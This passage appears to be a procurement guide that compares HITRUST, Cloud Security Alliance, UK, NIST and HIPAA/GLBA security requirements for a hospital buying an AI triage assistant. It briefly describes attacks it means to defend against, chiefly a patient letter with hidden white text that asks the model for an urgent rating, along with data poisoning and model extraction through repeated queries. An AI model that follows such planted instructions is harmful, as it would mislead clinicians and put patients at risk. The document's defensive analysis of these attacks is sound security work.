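A hospital that wants more than a promise of "industry standards" could require the vendor to follow a published standard for AI systems, rather than write its own list of AI measures. Specialists maintain such a standard, and outside assessors can check whether a vendor complies. NIST's planned overlays may eventually serve this purpose. Three other candidates are HITRUST's AI security assessment, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and the UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice.

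Adopting a published standard could save time, because a single assessment could replace questionnaires from many hospitals. HITRUST, a US certification body best known in healthcare, sells an AI tool that answers such questionnaires from a vendor's earlier assessment. *HITRUST adds AI security tools & third-party risk updates* (Catugal, 2026) reports HITRUST's estimate that the tool saves about seven hours on an 80-question form. The tool can answer up to 70% of common questions with 90% accuracy. On that form it might answer 56 questions and get five or six wrong, so a hospital would do better to read the assessment itself.

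A published standard also makes it easier to prove what a contract requires. A customer who sues over a promise of "industry standards" has to establish what those standards were, which the customer in the Silverpop case failed to do. If the contract names a published text, both sides can look up its requirements. This only helps if the text is definite, and the three candidates differ a good deal in how definite they are.

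### How the three standards work

HITRUST publishes a general security framework, and outside firms it accredits assess companies against it. Its AI assessment adds requirements for AI systems in use. HITRUST at first offered this only as an addition to a general assessment, arguing that nobody can judge the security of an AI system without also judging the technology underneath. It now sells the AI certificate separately, according to HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition*. The original reasoning still applies, so the hospital should ask a vendor with only the AI certificate for evidence about its ordinary security as well.

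The original specification had up to 44 AI requirements, and Catugal puts the number at 55 as of October 2026. Only a company that provides a deployed AI system can be certified, so the triage vendor would qualify but the hospital would not.

The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry association that publishes security guidance for cloud services. Its AI Controls Matrix has 247 controls in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The matrix includes the alliance's existing catalogue for cloud services and adds a Model Security domain with 13 controls. Each control has a short specification, followed by longer guidance for each kind of company involved. The triage vendor may count as two kinds, because it sells an application and also fine-tuned a model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) apply to companies that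 develop "foundational or fine-tuned AI models". An exhibit that cites the matrix should therefore state which role the vendor has accepted.

The UK code is voluntary and sets out thirteen principles. The government commissioned Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to write a companion guide, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The guide describes the code as the basis for a global standard, TS 104 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and is meant for use with both documents. One of its scenarios is a hospital chatbot that gives general health advice and books appointments, similar to the triage assistant.

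### The four measures in each standard

HITRUST has the most specific wording on rate limits. Its "Model Rate Limiting / Throttling" provision requires the system to cap both how many API calls "a user" can make in a set period and how quickly those calls can follow one another. Every AI assessment includes this requirement, whatever the type of model. The alliance's control AIS-08, "API Security", specifies only "processes, procedures, and technical measures to secure APIs", and the guidance gives rate limiting as an example of secure design. Sotiropoulos lists rate limiting among measures that could reduce misuse of AI, such as its use to produce misinformation.

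These texts don't all address the same attack. HITRUST's stated aims are to prevent denial-of-service attacks and to hinder attackers who experiment on the model. The research organisation RAND also recommends capping requests from each source, but its list of AI security controls links the cap to overuse and denial of service, not to model theft. The difference affects how high a vendor sets the limit, because a cap that keeps the triage assistant responsive could be far too high to slow down a rival who is copying it.

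HITRUST has three requirements on adversarial inputs, titled "Input filtering", "Log AI system inputs and outputs" and "Monitor AI system inputs and outputs". The alliance's AIS-09, "Input Validation", requires a company to "validate, filter, modify or block, as necessary, input against adversarial patterns". Its guidance covers every source of input, including data feeds, so it would apply to the white-text letter as well as to what patients type. Sotiropoulos lists prompt injection among the threats the UK guide addresses, and monitoring and logging among its measures.

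The alliance's AIS-15, "Prompt Differentiation", is more ambitious. It requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions. The guidance suggests putting marker text around each kind of input. Developers have no dependable way to keep instructions and data apart inside a language model, so a vendor that promised to meet AIS-15 in full might be unable to do so. The hospital would have a strong claim in theory, but a careful vendor would refuse to sign or ask to exclude the control.

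The titles of HITRUST's training-data requirements can mislead. One is called "Dataset sanitization" and another "Additional Training Data Measures". The second applies only to machine-learning models that are not generative, although its title suggests a defence against poisoning for any model. It would therefore not cover a triage assistant built on a language model. Where it does apply, the vendor only has to evaluate, at least twice a year, whether extra steps are needed, such as training the model on examples of attacks, and take any it considers necessary. For personal data, HITRUST has "Data minimization or anonymization", which applies if the vendor used confidential or sensitive data to train or tune the model.

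The alliance's guidance on AIS-09 extends input validation to training data and mentions poisoning, and the Model Security domain has controls aimed at poisoned models. In the UK guide, Sotiropoulos defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data "to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content". This covers samples an attacker has planted but not a patient's correctly recorded name and diagnosis. A hospital that borrowed the definition would have to ask separately for personal data to be removed.

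For model extraction, HITRUST's main requirement beyond rate limiting is "Limit output specificity and precision". The vendor can meet it by revealing less to attackers, for instance by rounding or omitting the model's confidence score. This would do little to protect the triage assistant, because the nurse needs the rating itself, which is what a rival would collect. The alliance mentions model theft in its guidance on AIS-08. Its Model Security domain also protects the model's weights (its parameters), which mainly helps against theft of the file. Sotiropoulos lists extraction among the attacks that the guide should help to prevent.

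| Measure | HITRUST AI assessment | AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | UK code and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| API rate limiting | Requirement | Recommendation (guidance on AIS-08) | Recommendation |
| Adversarial input monitoring | Requirement | Requirement (AIS-09) | Recommendation |
| Training-data sanitisation | Requirement; a further one for confidential data | Recommendation (guidance on AIS-09), alongside controls on poisoned models | Recommendation, for malicious content |
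| Model extraction defences | Requirement, if the model or its data is confidential | Recommendation (guidance on AIS-08) | Recommendation |
| Outside assessment | Accredited assessor | Optional third-party audit | None provided in the guide |

All three cover each of the measures at least in part. The UK entries are all recommendations because the code is voluntary, but a contract could make them binding. A contract could also make the alliance's guidance binding, but it would have to do so explicitly. A vendor that promised only to meet the matrix's controls could argue that it had secured its API by other means and did not have to impose a rate limit.

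### What an assessor checks

HITRUST tells assessors to examine five things about the rate limit: whether the vendor has a policy on limiting calls, whether it has procedures for carrying out the policy, whether the limit is in place, whether the vendor measures how the limit performs, and whether it deals with the problems it finds. To check that the limit is in place, HITRUST suggests reviewing the AI model to make sure that the system limits the number and rate of calls. An assessor who does this will know that a limit exists and operates, but not whether it would stop anyone from copying the model.

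HITRUST comes closer to testing effectiveness by requiring "security evaluations such as AI red teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a system. It explains this requirement with the question "Are the countermeasures working?" The hospital should ask to see the results of that testing, since they bear more directly on its risk than the certificate does.

HITRUST can also certify a vendor despite some deficiencies, so a certified vendor might not fully meet the rate-limiting requirement. Assessors' experience may vary too. A working group of HITRUST's assessors recommended that each team have a record of assessing AI systems. Because the subject is so new, it suggested that a team without one could file a letter explaining how it had compensated, for example through training.

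The alliance's assurance programme, STAR for AI, has two levels. At Level 1, the vendor answers 320 questions about itself and submits the answers to the alliance's registry. At Level 2, a third party audits the vendor. The matrix requires an independent assessment at least once a year (control A&A-02), and the guidance recommends adversarial testing "where applicable". Whether a Level 2 auditor attempts prompt injection may therefore depend on how the auditor and the vendor plan the audit.

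In the guide, Sotiropoulos deliberately left out how to verify that a company follows the UK code, because standards bodies write such specifications separately. The guide can help someone design tests, but a hospital that cites the code would have to agree on those tests with the vendor or accept the vendor's word that it complies.

A vendor might instead offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. By the alliance's own comparison, ISO 42001 fully matches 59% of the matrix's controls and partly matches another 39%. But the comparison gives every control equal weight, and many of the 247 concern ordinary matters such as data centres and business continuity. The comparison doesn't show that a company with the ISO certificate limits queries or checks its training data. HITRUST, which sells an alternative, makes the fair point that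 governance "does not prove that an AI system is secure".

The customer has work to do under any of these schemes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certificate, look for gaps that matter to their own use, raise any concerns, and then track whether the provider fixes the critical findings.

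### How much assurance a hospital needs

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) sets out seven phases for hospitals buying AI products, from deciding whether they need AI at all to ending their use of the product. The council is a US coalition of healthcare organisations, and its cybersecurity group has more than 480 members, including hospitals, insurers and device makers. The guide is voluntary, and vendors cannot be certified against it. The council presents it as an addition to a hospital's existing process for assessing vendors.

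In the first phase, the hospital rates the system's possible impact on safety and operations as low, medium, high or critical. The triage assistant could fit two of these ratings. "AI-driven triage systems" are listed as high impact, but clinical decision support is listed as medium if clinicians make the final decision, and the assistant only makes suggestions to a nurse. The medium rating depends on people reviewing every output and catching errors, which may happen when the nurse has time to read each message. During a flu outbreak, when patients are waiting and the nurse works down the assistant's list in order, its ordering largely determines who is seen first, so the high rating fits better.

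The hospital can sensibly use the rating to decide how much proof to demand. The vendor's own answers to a questionnaire might be enough for a scheduling tool, but the hospital has good reason to insist on an outside assessment for the triage assistant, and that assessment should cover the model.

The guide also provides sample contract language and questions for vendors. According to the council's summary, the contract language covers data ownership, limits on training, product updates, performance standards and liability. The council warns that vendors do not report some AI risks, including leaks of training data, and that some vendors offer one-sided terms or refuse to sign a hospital's business associate agreement. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to demand a certificate, and the council offers a minimum set of questions for such organisations.

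### What the vendor can leave out

One objection to relying on a certificate is that the vendor strongly influences what it covers. HITRUST adjusts the AI assessment to the vendor's answers to three questions: what type of model it uses, whether confidential data went into training, tuning or the material the model looks up, and whether the model's design and parameters are confidential. Under the original specification, a system that follows hand-written rules had to meet 27 requirements, and a generative one 41 to 44.

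If a vendor answers no to both questions about confidentiality, the requirement to limit the precision of outputs does not apply. The triage vendor could not honestly answer no to both, since it used patients' records for fine-tuning. But a hospital comparing two certified vendors should not assume that both faced the same requirements.

An AI vendor's certificate can also cover general security rather than AI-specific security. 24x7 Magazine's *Developer Healthcare AI Agents Achieves HITRUST e1 Certification* describes the certification of Hippocratic AI, a company that makes AI agents for healthcare. The e1 is HITRUST's basic general certificate and tests 44 essential security controls. HITRUST's AI assessment originally had up to 44 requirements too, so a hospital told that a vendor's AI platform is "HITRUST certified" on 44 controls could easily mistake the general certificate for the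 AI one.

A vendor can rely on its base-model supplier's assessment for some requirements, which HITRUST calls inheritance. This was at least partly possible for 25 of the original 44 requirements, including rate limiting, but only if the supplier had joined HITRUST's inheritance programme and had the relevant requirements assessed. Even then, the two companies' controls may serve different purposes. If the supplier caps the triage vendor's total traffic, the cap protects the supplier's servers, but one patient could still use up most of the vendor's allowance.

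### Versions that change

Published standards change over time. The matrix grew from 243 controls to 247 in its first revision, and HITRUST revises its framework more often. Version 11.6.0 came out in August 2025 with no new control requirements, according to Crowe's *HITRUST® October 2025 Quarterly Newsletter* (2025). Version 11.9 was out by the end of October 2026.

According to Bright Defense's *HITRUST CSF v11.8.0 Adds AI And Compliance Mappings*, new assessments at HITRUST's two lower levels had to use version 11.8.0 after 7 May 2026, but vendors that had already started under 11.7.0 could still submit their work. Two vendors certified in the same month might therefore have met different versions of the standard. An AI certificate issued with HITRUST's highest-level assessment is valid for two years, so it could describe a system as it was several versions earlier.

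Even stable wording would not guarantee consistent assessments. HITRUST acknowledges that, when it consulted on version 11.9, people asked for more guidance on how assessors should interpret and test certain requirements. Until assessors have that guidance, two of them could reach different results on the same vendor.

Yet the hospital also benefits from revision. A list in an exhibit stays the same after the contract is signed, whereas version 11.9 added coverage of AI agents, the kind of system where memory poisoning arises. HITRUST also requires the vendor to identify the AI threats to its system before deploying a new model, at least every six months, and after any AI security incident. The vendor would therefore have to consider attacks that nobody had listed. The best feature of HITRUST's text is that it combines a list with the continuing risk assessment valued by defenders of the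 general baseline.

### Numbers left to the vendor

None of the three texts specifies how many messages the triage vendor should let a patient send. HITRUST requires a limit but gives no figure, so a cap of ten thousand messages a day for each patient would appear to comply. The alliance's input validation control applies "according to organisational policies", which leaves the vendor to write the policy. In the UK guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

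This is reasonable because a standard has to serve many kinds of customer, and a limit that suits a hospital's website would be far too low for a company that processes insurance claims in bulk. But it also means that adopting a standard settles less than it seems to. Even HITRUST's phrase "a user" is ambiguous. If the hospital's website sends every patient's message to the vendor through one account, the hospital might count as the user, and the vendor could meet the requirement without limiting any single patient.

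The hospital can add its own figures to the contract, but the assessor's report would not cover them unless the vendor paid for an extra check. If every hospital did the same, the vendor would again have to collect different evidence for each. A reasonable compromise is to add figures only where the hospital's circumstances are unusual, such as the cap for each patient, and to rely on the standard for the rest.

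### Evidence and uptake

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown that certified AI systems resist attack better than others. HITRUST advertises its certification as the only one "proven to work", citing the 99.62% of certified environments that did not report a breach in 2025. That figure covers all of its certificates, not just those for AI. There is also no comparison group of similar uncertified companies, and companies that pay for certification may have been more careful to begin with. The white-text letter would probably not count as a breach, so the figure could be just as high even if such attacks were common.

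HITRUST also reports that its AI requirements cover over 97% of the attack techniques in two catalogues kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It reviewed 4,761 articles about threats as part of this analysis. This is useful evidence that the requirements have few gaps, and a hospital drafting its own list would struggle to match them. But HITRUST matched requirements to techniques on paper, so the figure does not measure how often an attack fails against a vendor that meets the requirements.

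Uptake is hard to judge because HITRUST's announcement of the separate AI certificate doesn't include the number of vendors that hold one, and Bregkou gives no number for STAR for AI. A hospital that insists on an AI certificate from the start may find that few triage vendors have one. It would be safer to ask first which standard each vendor already follows, and whether an outside assessor has examined the triage product itself.

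## Do NIST's documents cover the four measures?

When the hospital asks its triage vendor which security standard it follows, the vendor may well name NIST. That is a respectable answer for ordinary security, but whether it covers attacks on the model depends on which NIST document the vendor means and how the vendor has filled in the blanks that NIST leaves in many of its controls.

### The catalogue and the baselines

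SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls that NIST describes as "flexible and customizable", and no organisation has to implement all of them. Each control has a code. SC-5, for example, is the fifth control in the family on protecting systems and communications. Many controls also have numbered enhancements that strengthen them or add a related function, so SC-5(3) is the third enhancement of SC-5.

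NIST's SP 800-53B, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), shows which controls from the catalogue belong to the low, moderate and high security baselines and to a separate privacy baseline. Some controls belong to none of them. To choose a security baseline, an organisation rates the harm that would follow if someone disclosed the system's information, altered it or made it unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest one decides the baseline. A wrong triage rating could delay urgent treatment, so the assistant needs at least the moderate baseline and arguably the high one.

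NIST calls a baseline a "starting point" that the organisation is supposed to tailor, adding controls where its risks require them and removing any it can justify doing without. NIST also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, and warns that an organisation facing one of them will probably need additional controls. One condition is that legislation or regulation requires specialised protection for the information, which seems to describe patients' records.

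A vendor that followed this process would therefore look beyond the moderate baseline. That supports the view that a general baseline is enough, as long as the contract promises the process as well as the controls. If the contract mentions only the moderate baseline, the hospital could argue that tailoring is part of SP 800-53B. It would then have to show which extra controls a competent vendor would have added. The Silverpop customer lost its negligence claim because it lacked that kind of evidence.

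The vendor's paperwork may not help much either. NIST expects an organisation to account for every control in its chosen baseline and to record its reasons for removing any. A hospital can ask to see the vendor's record, but it may contain nothing about model extraction, because the vendor does not have to explain why it never added a control from outside the baseline.

### Blanks for the vendor to fill in

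Many controls contain blanks marked "organization-defined", which can leave a lot for the organisation to decide. Under SC-5, on denial-of-service attacks, the organisation chooses whether to "protect against" or only "limit" their effects. It then fills in the types of attack it means and the controls it will use against each type.

In a hosted service, the vendor normally fills in these blanks. It could define the attacks as floods of network traffic and buy a device that filters them, an example NIST gives in its discussion of the control, and it would then meet SC-5 in full. A patient could still stall the queue by sending thousands of very long messages from a genuine account, because the messages would pass through the filter as normal traffic and tie up the model's processors.

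The hospital can use the same blanks to make SC-5 specific. Its contract could name requests that exhaust the model's computing capacity as a type of attack, and a cap on requests from each patient's account as the control. The vendor would then have a definite duty, which its auditor could check as part of a familiar control. This is an advantage of building on SP 800-53, but the hospital gets it only by writing AI-specific terms into the contract.

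### The nearest control for each measure

SP 800-53 has at least one control close to each of the four measures. The table lists the controls by official title, with their place in SP 800-53B and in NIST's January 2026 outline of an AI overlay.

| Measure | Nearest controls | In the moderate baseline? | January 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| API rate limiting | SC-5, "Denial-of-Service Protection" | Yes | Proposed, no guidance yet |
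| | SC-5(3), "Detection and Monitoring" | No | New guidance |
| Adversarial input monitoring | SI-10, "Information Input Validation" | Yes | Proposed, no guidance yet |
| | SI-4, "System Monitoring" | Yes | Proposed, no guidance yet |
| | SI-4(2), "Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis" | Yes | New guidance |
| Training-data sanitisation (malicious samples) | SI-7, "Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity" | Yes | Proposed, no guidance yet |
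| | SR-4, "Provenance" | No | Proposed, no guidance yet |
| Training-data sanitisation (personal data) | SI-19, "De-identification" | No (privacy baseline only) | Two enhancements proposed, no guidance yet |
| Model extraction defences | SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration" | No | New guidance |
| | SI-15, "Information Output Filtering" | No | Proposed, no guidance yet |

Choosing the high baseline would not fill the gaps, because SC-5(3), SR-4, SC-7(10) and SI-15 are in none of the baselines and SI-19 is only in the privacy baseline.

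The closest wording to a rate limit is in SC-5(2), an enhancement that is also outside every baseline. It covers managing capacity during a flooding attack. *SC-5 Denial-of-service Protection*, an online copy of the control, shows that its guidance mentions "usage priorities, quotas, partitioning, or load balancing". A quota for each account is effectively a rate limit. SC-5(3) is less useful because it calls for tools that detect signs of an attack, which a vendor could have without capping use.

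Of the four measures, the moderate baseline covers input monitoring best, since it includes all three of the nearest controls. A vendor on that baseline must already validate inputs and use automated tools to monitor its system, but it is less clear what the vendor has to look for. In ordinary software, an input is valid if it has the right type, length and format, and the letter with white text would pass all three checks. SI-10(6), "Injection Prevention", sounds closer to the problem, but no baseline includes it.

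Training data is harder to fit into the catalogue. SI-7 covers detecting unauthorised changes to software and information. It would help if an intruder altered the hospital's records after the vendor had approved them for fine-tuning, but it would do little about a malicious sample already in a public dataset when someone downloaded it, because nothing changed afterwards. SR-4 is more relevant to that case because it covers provenance, the history of where a component or its data came from, but a vendor on the moderate baseline can leave it out.

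For personal data, the hospital would have to ask for the privacy baseline by name. That baseline includes SI-19 and SI-12(2), which is about minimising personal information in "testing, training, and research". The catalogue dates from 2020, so "training" could easily mean teaching staff to use a system. NIST now proposes SI-12(2) for its AI overlay, but a contract should say that "training" includes training a model.

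Of the four measures, NIST's documents cover defences against model extraction least well. Exfiltration usually means moving data out of a system without permission, for instance by copying a file of model weights to an outside server, but the rival who copies the triage assistant receives only the answers the service is meant to give. SI-15 could in principle restrict those answers. However, neither SI-15 nor the exfiltration control is in a baseline, so a vendor can implement every control in the high baseline without having considered model extraction.

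### NIST's draft overlay for AI

The best evidence on whether the moderate baseline is enough for AI comes from NIST's attempt to build on it. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of its first AI overlay before a workshop. The outline covers two uses of predictive AI, meaning systems that learn from past data to forecast or classify. In one, a company predicts when its equipment will fail. In the other, an employer's system reads applicants' CVs, predicts who will succeed, and learns from the results of interviews and hiring.

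The CV system has much in common with the triage assistant. Strangers submit documents, the system ranks the people who sent them, and the documents may later influence the model.

NIST first matched the attacks and defences in its taxonomy, the 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues, to controls in SP 800-53. It then assumed that an organisation had implemented the moderate baseline and identified the controls the organisation would already have. Finally, it tailored the selected controls to the two use cases.

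The outline has eleven worked examples. Five are already in the moderate baseline: AC-6 (least privilege), CM-2 and CM-4 (managing configurations and changes), RA-5 (scanning for vulnerabilities) and SI-4(2). The six outside it are SC-5(3), SC-7(10), SI-3(8) (detecting unauthorised commands) and three enhancements on how developers test and improve their systems. NIST's decision to add those six implies that it does not consider the moderate baseline sufficient for predictive AI.

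NIST rewrote the discussion that accompanies each of the eleven controls but did not change their required wording. For RA-5, it also filled in a blank, specifying scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.

NIST found suitable controls in SP 800-53, a catalogue from 2020, and left their wording unchanged, which gives some support to people who rely on the general baseline. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the SP 800-53 controls as a "common technical foundation" for managing risks to AI with methods similar to those used for any software. The consultancy dig8ital's claim that SP 800-53 already covers AI agents is defensible if it means that the catalogue has controls a vendor could apply to them.

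The rewritten discussion of SI-4(2) shows why that may not satisfy a customer. NIST now suggests that automated tools should identify attempts to poison a model or make it err, as well as unusual activity that may come from someone trying to extract information about it. A vendor that implemented SI-4(2) years ago with tools that monitor only its servers and network would have met the control as written, and its promise to keep meeting the control would not clearly oblige it to monitor the model.

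The new guidance on SC-7(10) makes an even bigger difference, because without it a vendor could reasonably read the control as being about stolen files. NIST assumes that, once a model is in use, boundary protections will prevent exfiltration of its algorithms and training data "as a function of application usage". The control would therefore cover information that leaks through normal use of the service, which is how the rival copies the triage assistant. NIST also suggests testing whether an attacker can put data into the model that helps extract more information.

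SC-5(3) is less satisfactory. The new guidance mentions "uncontrolled queries" and recommends that unusual activity trigger alerts and a response, but neither it nor the rest of the outline calls for a cap on requests. NIST also labels SC-5(3) with the taxonomy's code for model extraction, although the guidance is mostly about corrupted data and overload. The label makes some sense because a monitor that detects a surge of queries might catch a rival collecting answers. But the guidance doesn't specify how many queries are too many, or what to do about an attacker who makes too few queries to trigger an alert.

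NIST's guidance on SI-3(8) recommends checking inputs for system-level commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. The instruction in the patient's letter is an ordinary English sentence asking for an urgent rating, so such a check would probably let it through. The comparison with SQL injection suits the predictive systems NIST had in mind better than an assistant built on a language model.

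The outline is still a discussion draft, and NIST notes that its list of controls is incomplete. It names 48 more controls and enhancements that NIST may include, but gives no guidance on them. These include SC-5, SI-4, SI-7, SI-10, SI-15 and SR-4, so NIST has at least considered the relevant parts of its catalogue. NIST also asked whether to create controls that SP 800-53 does not contain, and whether to assume something other than the moderate baseline.

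That assumption causes a small problem with personal data. Two of the 48 are enhancements of SI-19, one of them for differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise so that no individual's record has much effect on the result. NIST says an overlay may include an enhancement without its basic control because it assumes the organisation already has that control. But SI-19 is not in the moderate baseline, so a vendor with only that baseline might not have the control that these enhancements build on.

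This guidance is separate from the text of the controls, as it is in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, so a hospital that later adopts the overlay should make the vendor promise to follow both the controls and the guidance.

### The Cyber AI Profile and the attack taxonomy

In December 2025, NIST issued the preliminary draft of its guide to applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. A profile prioritises the framework's general outcomes for a particular situation. The hospital could use the profile as an agenda for a meeting with the vendor about which protections matter most.

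The profile covers three areas, and only one of them is about protecting AI systems. The other two are using AI to defend against cyberattacks and resisting attackers who use AI. A vendor could truthfully claim to be working on the Cyber AI Profile because it had bought an AI tool that detects intruders on its network, even though that tool would do nothing to protect the triage model. A contract that cites the profile should therefore specify the area called "Securing AI System Components".

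Even then, the vendor would not have promised a particular defence. Megas and colleagues describe the framework as "voluntary guidance". They say the profile offers prioritised, technology-neutral recommendations and does not replace existing frameworks. They wrote the draft to gather comments for a later draft. NCCoE held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026, and its page still lists the project as reviewing comments.

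The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2e2025, defines attacks, describes ways to mitigate them and gives each attack a code. The parties could use it to settle what "model extraction" or "poisoning" means in their contract, which would prevent some arguments after an incident. It could also help the hospital show that an attack was foreseeable if NIST had already described it in detail. But a vendor that promises to "use the NIST taxonomy" has mainly agreed to its definitions, which do not oblige the vendor to prevent the attacks.

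Either document could still influence vendors through the Pentagon's purchasing. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that Congress has directed the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing the security of the AI it buys. The firm expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance because it has often required contractors to follow NIST's cybersecurity standards. If that happens, vendors who sell to the military may adopt the same practices for all their customers. A hospital could benefit, but it could not enforce the Pentagon's terms.

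NIST's guidance on incidents is unsettled too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting, attended by more than 400 people, about attacks on AI systems and harms from their misuse or malfunction. It lists future work that includes updating SP 800-61, NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of a model's developers, deployers and users. For now, a vendor's promise to handle incidents "in accordance with NIST" does not settle whether the hospital, the triage vendor or the base-model company has to investigate a copied model.

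### The present state of the overlays

NIST plans five publications in the overlay series, all numbered IR 8605. The first will explain the method, and volumes A to D will cover predictive AI, generative AI, controls for AI developers, and AI agents. The triage vendor would mainly need the volume on generative AI, because its assistant runs on a language model. The volume for developers would probably apply too, because the vendor fine-tuned that model.

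The work is behind schedule. NIST aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for the drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 but lists neither draft and still offers the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

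The October update also renamed the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems). The change follows the September 2026 executive order that tells federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not altered the documents it had already issued, so both names will remain in use. A contract can avoid confusion by citing a publication's number and date.

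The overlays will be voluntary even when they are final. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them. A vendor could therefore adopt one suggestion and claim to follow the overlays, unless the contract lists the controls it must implement.

### What a vendor promises when it cites NIST

A hospital may meet several versions of the NIST promise, and they differ greatly in what they oblige the vendor to do.

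| Wording in the contract | What the vendor has promised | What that means for the four measures |
|---|---|---|
| "NIST compliant" | To follow an unnamed document | No definite duty |
| "Aligned with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework" | To pursue the framework's outcomes by means it chooses | No specific duty |
| "Meets SP 800-171" | To protect information as the US government requires of outside organisations that hold its sensitive data | No measure by name, and perhaps no duty for patients' records |
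| "Uses SP 800-53 controls" | To use some controls from the catalogue | Depends on which ones it selected |
| "Implements the SP 800-53B moderate baseline" | To implement the selected controls, with its own tailoring and its own entries in the blanks | General duties on denial of service, input validation, monitoring and integrity; nothing specific on extraction |
| "Follows NIST's AI security guidance" | To take account of voluntary documents, some of them drafts | No definite duty until the contract names a text and the controls in it |

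Of these promises, the moderate baseline would give the hospital the strongest case if the vendor ignored attacks through inputs. It requires the vendor to monitor its system and validate inputs, and the vendor would struggle to justify exempting the model. The hospital would have a weaker case over poisoned public data, and almost nothing to cite if a rival copied the assistant.

The hospital can improve the promise considerably using NIST's own text. It can ask for the moderate and privacy baselines, add SC-5(2), SC-5(3), SC-7(10), SI-15 and SR-4 by code, and fill in the blanks that affect the model. This should be easier to negotiate than a list in unfamiliar language, since a vendor that already uses SP 800-53 will have staff and auditors who understand the codes.

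The contract would still need to state that copying through ordinary queries counts as exfiltration under SC-7(10), because the control's title alone does not make this clear to the vendor. The hospital could take that interpretation from the January outline, but it should write it out in the exhibit rather than cite the draft, which NIST may change before publication.

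## Do the HIPAA and GLBA security rules cover the four measures?

Unlike NIST's documents, HIPAA binds the triage vendor, as the hospital's business associate, whether or not the contract mentions it. Its Security Rule also requires the hospital to get the vendor's promise to comply in a contract. The HIPAA promise in the exhibit therefore gives the hospital little that the law did not already require, and the promise's value depends on what the rule requires for an AI system.

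### What each rule protects

The Security Rule protects electronic health information that can be linked to a person ("patient data" below). The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*. Section 164.306(a) requires an organisation to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the patient data it creates, receives, maintains or transmits. The organisation must also protect the data against any threat it can reasonably anticipate.

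Integrity means nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authority. Availability means an authorised person can get and use the data on demand. The rule therefore covers more than secrecy, and a vendor may have failed in its duty if an attack locks nurses out of patients' messages, even if the attacker reads none of them.

The FTC's Safeguards Rule (eCFR, *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*) protects "customer information", meaning any record containing nonpublic personal information about a financial institution's customer. It applies to the vendor only through section 314.4(f), which requires the institution to choose service providers capable of appropriate safeguards, require those safeguards by contract and reassess the providers periodically. A vendor that promises a lender it will "comply with GLBA" is therefore agreeing to follow a rule written for the lender.

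The promise also leaves unclear which GLBA standard applies. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) explains that Congress told several federal agencies to write safeguards standards under GLBA. Banks follow interagency guidelines from their own regulators rather than the FTC's rule, so a vendor that serves both a bank and a mortgage lender should specify which standard applies to each.

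The HIPAA and GLBA security rules apply to an AI model only if it contains or reveals protected data, or if an attack on it endangers such data elsewhere.

### A stolen model with no patient data

Suppose the vendor had trained its triage model only on textbooks and invented cases, and a rival copied it by submitting more invented cases and collecting the ratings. Those ratings would not describe real patients, so the rival would have obtained no patient data, and the Security Rule would give the hospital no clear ground for complaint.

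The result could differ if the thief broke into the vendor's servers and took the model file. If those servers also held patients' messages, the break-in would raise questions about the vendor's access controls, whatever the thief took.

The Safeguards Rule covers slightly more systems, because its definition of an information system includes any system connected to one containing customer information. A lender would normally need multi-factor authentication for a server that held only a model if that server was connected to its loan database. But the lender has to notify the FTC only when someone acquires unencrypted customer information without permission and at least 500 consumers are affected, so it would not have to report the theft of the model alone.

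### A fine-tuned model that can repeat records

The real triage assistant learned from several years of the hospital's records and may be able to reproduce parts of them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, discussed this possibility in its proposal to revise the Security Rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). HHS wrote that the HIPAA rules protect patient data in "AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data" that a regulated organisation maintains for its healthcare functions. It noted that generative AI tools have already produced names and personal information from their training data.

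HHS presented this as the effect of the existing rules, so it does not depend on the proposal becoming final, but it is the department's interpretation and not part of the regulation's text. If that interpretation is right, the vendor must protect a model file that contains patients' records much as it protects the records themselves. An answer that showed one patient another patient's history could also be an unlawful disclosure.

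A model's parameters are less clearly a "record" under the Safeguards Rule, though the definition covers records "in paper, electronic, or other form". The rule more clearly covers what an attacker may learn, because it treats the fact that someone is or has been a lender's customer as personal financial information. A membership inference attack on a model trained only on the lender's customers could reveal that fact without reproducing any account numbers.

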